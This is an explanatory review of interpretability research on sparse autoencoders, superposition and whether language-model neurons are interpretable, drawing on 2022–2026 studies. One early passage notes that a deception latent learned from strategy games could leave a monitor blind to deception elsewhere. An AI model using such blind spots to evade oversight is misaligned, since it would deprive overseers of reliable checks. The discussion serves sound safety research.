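In a toy network, the weights show which directions the network uses for features. A blog post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …*, discusses whether an autoencoder's latents have a similar basis in a language model's weights. Its hypothetical example is a model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. Even though the model never learned a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, an autoencoder trained on its activations for Wikipedia articles might learn a latent for that style, because the latent helps compress those activations.

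In the post's second example, an autoencoder trained on a collection of strategy games might learn a latent for deception when the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. Someone monitoring the latent would then miss deception in other settings. The post proposes mixing five real latents with five invented ones and testing whether anyone can tell them apart without the dataset. Training the autoencoder on the same text as the model wouldn't solve the problem, because a concept can be common in the text without the model using it.

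Some theory defines a feature's value by the text alone. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes this approach and examines whether that value can be read from a model's activations. This definition works for studying capacity, but it means a feature can be readable even if the model never uses it.

Two results suggest that the concern is realistic. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier findings that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce clean-looking latents. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Readable latents and good scores therefore aren't enough to show that a trained model uses the latents, though neither result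 means that its latents are false.

### The first attempt on a language model

A 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders from the AI safety company Conjecture already showed the difference between toy data and language models. On artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the true directions. It did so with dictionaries one to eight times the number of features, though somewhat less accurately at the larger sizes.

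The team looked for ways to tell whether a dictionary was the right size without knowing the true features. On the artificial data, dead latents appeared once the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed best when the smaller one was the right size, because a dictionary can learn many incorrect sets of features but only one correct set.

A six-layer transformer with a width of 256 showed neither sign clearly. In the layer the report highlights, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. Taken at face value, the lack of dead latents suggested more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. The team called this very weak evidence.

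An author later regretted publishing that number and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been trained too briefly. The L1 penalty was also divided by the number of latents, so larger dictionaries had a weaker penalty, which could have kept unneeded latents alive. Other possible explanations in the report include background noise and features that correspond to a spread of directions instead of one. The result is therefore poor evidence for extreme superposition, but it did show that a method that succeeds on toy data won't necessarily succeed on language models.

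### Is the argument circular?

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy models and the problem of polysemantic neurons led researchers to try autoencoders on language models. Some now use autoencoder results as evidence for superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, and concludes that the features' directions must be nearly at right angles to each other, as superposition requires.

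That conclusion follows only if the latents are features of the model. An autoencoder with more latents than dimensions can return more directions than dimensions, whatever the activations contain. Suppose a network stores two independent, normally distributed quantities on perpendicular axes. There is no superposition, and neither quantity is sparse. Four latents, one for each direction along each axis, reconstruct every activation perfectly, with an average total activation of 1.27 per unit of vector length. Eight latents spaced 45 degrees apart also do so with two active latents per input, but their average total activation is 1.05. An L1 penalty therefore favours the eight latents, even though the network stores only two quantities.

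Activations alone can't show whether features share dimensions, because m perpendicular directions can describe any activation vector in m dimensions exactly. To argue for superposition, researchers have to show that more than m directions describe the activations more sparsely, and that the model uses those directions.

Counting concepts without an autoencoder doesn't avoid the problem either. Nalagatla and colleagues represent each token by the signs of its activation coordinates, then group tokens with similar sign patterns. They found between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts per model, such as a group containing "Paris" and its translations. But a large number of readable groups doesn't require overlapping directions, because ten independent yes-or-no features on ten perpendicular axes already have 1,024 combinations, each of which could count as a readable concept.

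Other evidence depends less on autoencoders. Deng and colleagues compared embeddings with random vectors, and a method that finds sparse features everywhere would not have distinguished the two. Shi and colleagues also describe a study by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found early-layer neurons in Pythia models that each respond to several unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from other word pairs. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer has more features than neurons, and the three neurons might instead respond to finer features that together identify the word.

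The argument is circular only if its evidence is the number of latents. A non-circular test would start with more named features than dimensions, show that one readout can recover each of them despite the others, and check that the model uses them separately. For the tokens in the language model head, we at least know the features in advance. No comparable list exists for the middle layers, where researchers mostly use autoencoders.

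### Estimating the importance and sparsity curves

The scaling results suggest that little could be learned about the importance and sparsity curves from the losses of models of different sizes, as Elhage and colleagues had hoped to do. If a network drops the features it has no room for, its loss depends on each dropped feature's density and importance only through their product. If it represents every feature with some overlap, the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of frequency curves, so the more closely language models follow this law, the less can be inferred about the frequency curve from their losses.

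Researchers have measured parts of the sparsity curve. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, but tokens are only one kind of feature. Bereska and colleagues found that latents' shares of total activation in Pythia-70M also follow a power law. A latent's share depends on how often and how strongly it is active, and also on the autoencoder's size and sparsity penalty. The estimates of how many features are active at once give the sum of the densities, but not how that sum is divided between common and rare features.

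Less is known about importance. Liu and colleagues gave their toy features no importance weights, and the effective-feature measure treats large activations as important ones. Ablation can rank only the features that the autoencoder found. Shi and colleagues list as open questions how many features a trained model has and whether activations alone can prove superposition. The length of both curves is therefore unknown.

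## Do important features in language models get their own neurons or dimensions?

In the toy models, the most important features each have their own neuron or dimension, at least when features aren't too rare. Researchers can check whether this is true of individual features in a language model even without the importance curve. Whether a feature has its own neuron is a separate question there from whether it has its own dimension.

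The neurons are in a part of each layer called the MLP. One matrix computes them from the residual stream, and a second, the down projection, turns their activations into a vector that the model adds back to the residual stream. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes matter to the computation, and researchers call them a privileged basis.

The residual stream has no activation function applied to each coordinate separately. If someone rotated it and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, concludes that there is no reason for features to line up with the axes of such a space. A feature can have its own direction, at right angles to every other feature's, but that direction need not be a coordinate axis. Training doesn't treat all the coordinates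 alike, though, since massive activations appear in only a few of them.

A feature can have its own neuron and still share dimensions in the residual stream. In one small language model, 2,048 neurons write to a residual stream with 512 dimensions. Even if every neuron represented a single feature, most of their output vectors would have to overlap. Features can also be perpendicular to each other without having their own neurons, because their directions can lie at an angle to the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions rather than by what neurons respond to.

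Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down projection. In each case, they looked for a small set that lets the model choose correctly between verb forms such as "is" and "are" while the rest stay at their average values. They needed about a hundred times fewer neurons than output coordinates, and they suggest this is because only the neurons are a privileged basis.

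### A toy network with neurons

The hidden layer of the basic toy model has no activation function, so it resembles the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with one:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each network had ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. The researchers trained 1,000 networks at each density and kept the one with the lowest loss.

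| Density | Neurons with a single feature | The other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | Three features share two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | Five features share three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | Six features share four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | Eight features share five neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | Each feature uses a pair of neurons |

At densities between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features have their own neurons. The next three share two neurons in a binary code, in which one feature activates both neurons and the other two each activate a different one. Below a density of about 0.1, even the most important feature shares neurons. At the lowest densities, all ten features are represented, each by a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

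This task doesn't need a ReLU in the hidden layer. If the hidden layer had offsets, the network would use them to keep its neurons positive, where they behave linearly. The network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values is a better test because that task requires the ReLU. At a density of 0.3, each of its neurons handled one feature. At 0.01, the most important features still had mostly dedicated neurons, but at 0.001 every neuron handled many features. The density at which important features lose their own neurons therefore varies between networks, so we shouldn't expect 0.1 to be the threshold in a language model.

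Many neurons in the absolute-value network had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. When such a neuron fires strongly, its main feature is almost always present, but a weak activation could come from any of its other features.

Two features that share a neuron can interfere with each other unequally. Suppose a neuron receives feature 1 with a weight of 2 and feature 2 with a weight of −½, and passes its activation to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. When feature 1 has a value of 1, the neuron correctly adds 1 to feature 1's output but also adds a false 4 to feature 2's. When feature 2 has a value of −1, the neuron correctly adds 1 to feature 2's output and adds a false signal of only ¼ to feature 1's. The trained network used a second neuron to suppress the large false signal, which left feature 1 nearly free of interference even though it has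 no neuron of its own.

### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Elhage and colleagues pointed to several similarities between their toy models and real networks. Image and language models have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. The toy models would explain this if later layers represent rarer features. A floppy ear, for example, is rarer than an edge. They had also found that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic. They suggested that this layer might have to distinguish the English word "die" from the same spelling in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, which would require very rare features.

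The evidence is mixed on whether neurons are a natural unit for human understanding. Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that they are not. But in a 2022 experiment, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of MLP neurons in ordinary models and 60% in models with the SoLU activation function, though SoLU may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, a 2024 survey, reports that Gurnee and colleagues found many features in superposition in early layers and some neurons dedicated to high-level features in middle layers.

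A 2023 replication of Bricken and colleagues' work measured how widely autoencoder latents spread across neurons. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of the 2,048 neurons in the small model mentioned above, so each latent's direction had one weight per neuron. A latent counted as spread out if its ten largest weights supplied less than 35% of the sum of squared weights. The replication found that 92.1% of latents were spread out, 3.9% lay mainly on one neuron and 4.0% lay on roughly ten.

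These percentages leave out latents active on fewer than one token in 10,000, which made up about 60% of the autoencoder. They may also exaggerate the spread, because the down projection discards three quarters of the 2,048-dimensional space, so part of each latent's direction has no effect on the model. Noise in training may have spread the latents further. Even so, nearly all the latents lined up with neurons more closely than random directions would.

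### The 2026 case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Many current models compute each neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the neuron can do something different at each sign. Each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

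Figures from 2023 were far lower. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, and an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all differ, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have changed.

Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the percentage depends on how much weak activations count and what qualifies as a single job. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata attributes such mixtures to neurons starting to respond to related inputs during training. Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

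The strongest evidence against the older view comes from InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same images, but with later improvements in architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version were. Since the training data didn't change, rare features can't fully explain why the original's neurons were hard to interpret.

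Cammarata also trained versions of the new model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. This differs from the toy models, which place features that rarely occur together in opposite directions. But kinds of car share parts like wheels and windows, which toy features don't have.

The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

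Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show that features have their own neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is x₁ − x₂, where features 1 and 2 are unrelated and rarely occur together. The positive pole represents only feature 1 and the negative pole only feature 2, so neither pole looks mixed when checked separately. In the toy model this is an opposite pair, the most common form of sharing, and each feature has half a dimension. If every neuron in a model were like this, 100% of poles would represent a single feature, even though no feature would have a neuron to itself.

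### Judging neurons by what they add

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

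One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output in both cases. The 1% figure is therefore compatible with many neurons responding to unrelated inputs. The figure is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons.

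Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be read from neurons even if no single neuron is dedicated to it.

### How many neurons matter at once

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. On each token, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of the neurons in the experts the router chose and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

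They then grouped each neuron's activations by the parts of the model that caused them and the parts that used them. Most neurons had one group, or one whose effect far outweighed the others. Some were still polysemantic, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, however, because random text seldom strongly activates a neuron like the one for Colorado.

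inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Larger models are thus more selective about which neurons they use, yet a person would have to read far more neurons to follow one prediction.

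Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that runs on every token. When those neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router sends them similar tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate next.

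A network can use few neurons at a time without having one feature per neuron. In the toy network's paired code, each feature activates only two neurons, but every neuron is used for several features.

### Reading the signs of the residual stream

Nalagatla and colleagues also used the signs of the residual stream's coordinates to detect about 175 named concepts, such as animals and emotions, with 50 example words for each. The best single coordinate for each concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, depending on the model, compared with about 0.65 for random sets of words. A score of 0.87 could mean that the coordinate is positive for 87% of the concept's words and 13% of all others. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the coordinate would then falsely match about 13,000 tokens for a concept with 50 example words.

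The concepts clearly don't each have their own coordinate. Combining many coordinates separated them almost perfectly, and the concepts found without labels used a median of 18 to 181 coordinates each, depending on the model and where in it they were found. Flipping the signs of a concept's coordinates while the model was running made the model less likely to produce words for that concept, but only when more than about 200 to 500 coordinates were flipped.

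The signs would be informative along other axes too. If two vectors are θ degrees apart, their signs agree on a share 1 − θ/180 of randomly chosen axes, on average. Perpendicular vectors agree on half the axes, and vectors 60 degrees apart agree on two thirds. With 4,096 axes, this share typically varies by less than one percentage point, so one can estimate the angle quite accurately from the signs, whichever axes one uses. Reading concepts from signs therefore doesn't require the model to have aligned them with its coordinates. It also doesn't show whether any concept has its own direction perpendicular to the others, because such a direction could also involve hundreds of coordinates.

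### Features that share a neuron by accident

A neuron can mix features even when the layer has room for all of them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to many neurons. Some pressures then concentrate each feature on the neuron where its weight happened to be largest, and two features may end up on the same neuron. Cui and colleagues identify a sparsity penalty on the network's activity and noise in its neurons as two such pressures.

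A simple count shows how common such collisions could be. If each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random, the chance that a given feature has its neuron to itself is

(1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻¹

Of 1,000 features, 37% would have their own neuron if there were 1,000 neurons, 61% if there were 2,000, and 90% if there were 10,000. These figures assume that training never separates two features once they share a neuron.

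This calculation doesn't depend on importance, so the most important feature is as likely to share a neuron as the least important one. If most mixed neurons arose this way, the toy model's prediction would fail, even though the model is right about what happens when a network has too few dimensions for its features. The sparsity penalty on hidden activations, which removed superposition from Elhage and colleagues' networks, could also cause this accidental sharing.

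If two features share a neuron by accident, they should usually be unrelated, and the pairing should change when someone retrains the network from a different starting point. Cammarata finds that features on the same neuron are mostly related, which is evidence against accidents as the main cause of sharing in current models. The finding is also evidence against opposite pairs of independent features, but only for features at the same pole of a neuron.

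### Are the clean neurons the important ones?

None of this work shows that the more important features are the ones that get their own neurons. The toy model predicts which features will get them, but the 2026 studies mostly measure how many neurons have a clear function.

The closest evidence comes from Tigges and colleagues, who found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the better a short description fits. This matches the toy neurons with one main feature and several weak ones. But they compared strong and weak activations of the same neuron, not important and unimportant features. A strong activation also adds a longer vector to the residual stream, so it would tend to have a larger effect whatever the neuron represents.

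Whether a subject is singular or plural is probably one of the more useful features for a model of English to represent. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce Llama's choice of verb almost perfectly, so the choice depends on more than one neuron. But the 200 are counted across all the MLP steps between reading the noun and choosing the verb, and a neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts twice. A single neuron could still represent the subject's number at one of those steps.

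*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered the model about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the model had one neuron for everything people label as harmful, that neuron should have detected harmful text as well as the classifiers did. The model may spread the concept over several neurons, or it may not have a concept that corresponds to the labels.

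A direct test would measure three things for many features in one MLP layer: how much of the feature lies on a single neuron, how often it is active, and how much removing it raises the loss. The toy model predicts that, among equally common features, those with their own neuron matter more to the loss. The test could compare the replication's latents that lay mainly on one neuron, 3.9% of those it counted, with the rest, since the method for finding them already exists.

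The same test is harder in the residual stream. A researcher can collect the texts that activate a neuron and see whether they have anything in common. But to show that a feature has a dimension to itself, they would need to know the direction of every other feature in the model, including those no autoencoder has found.
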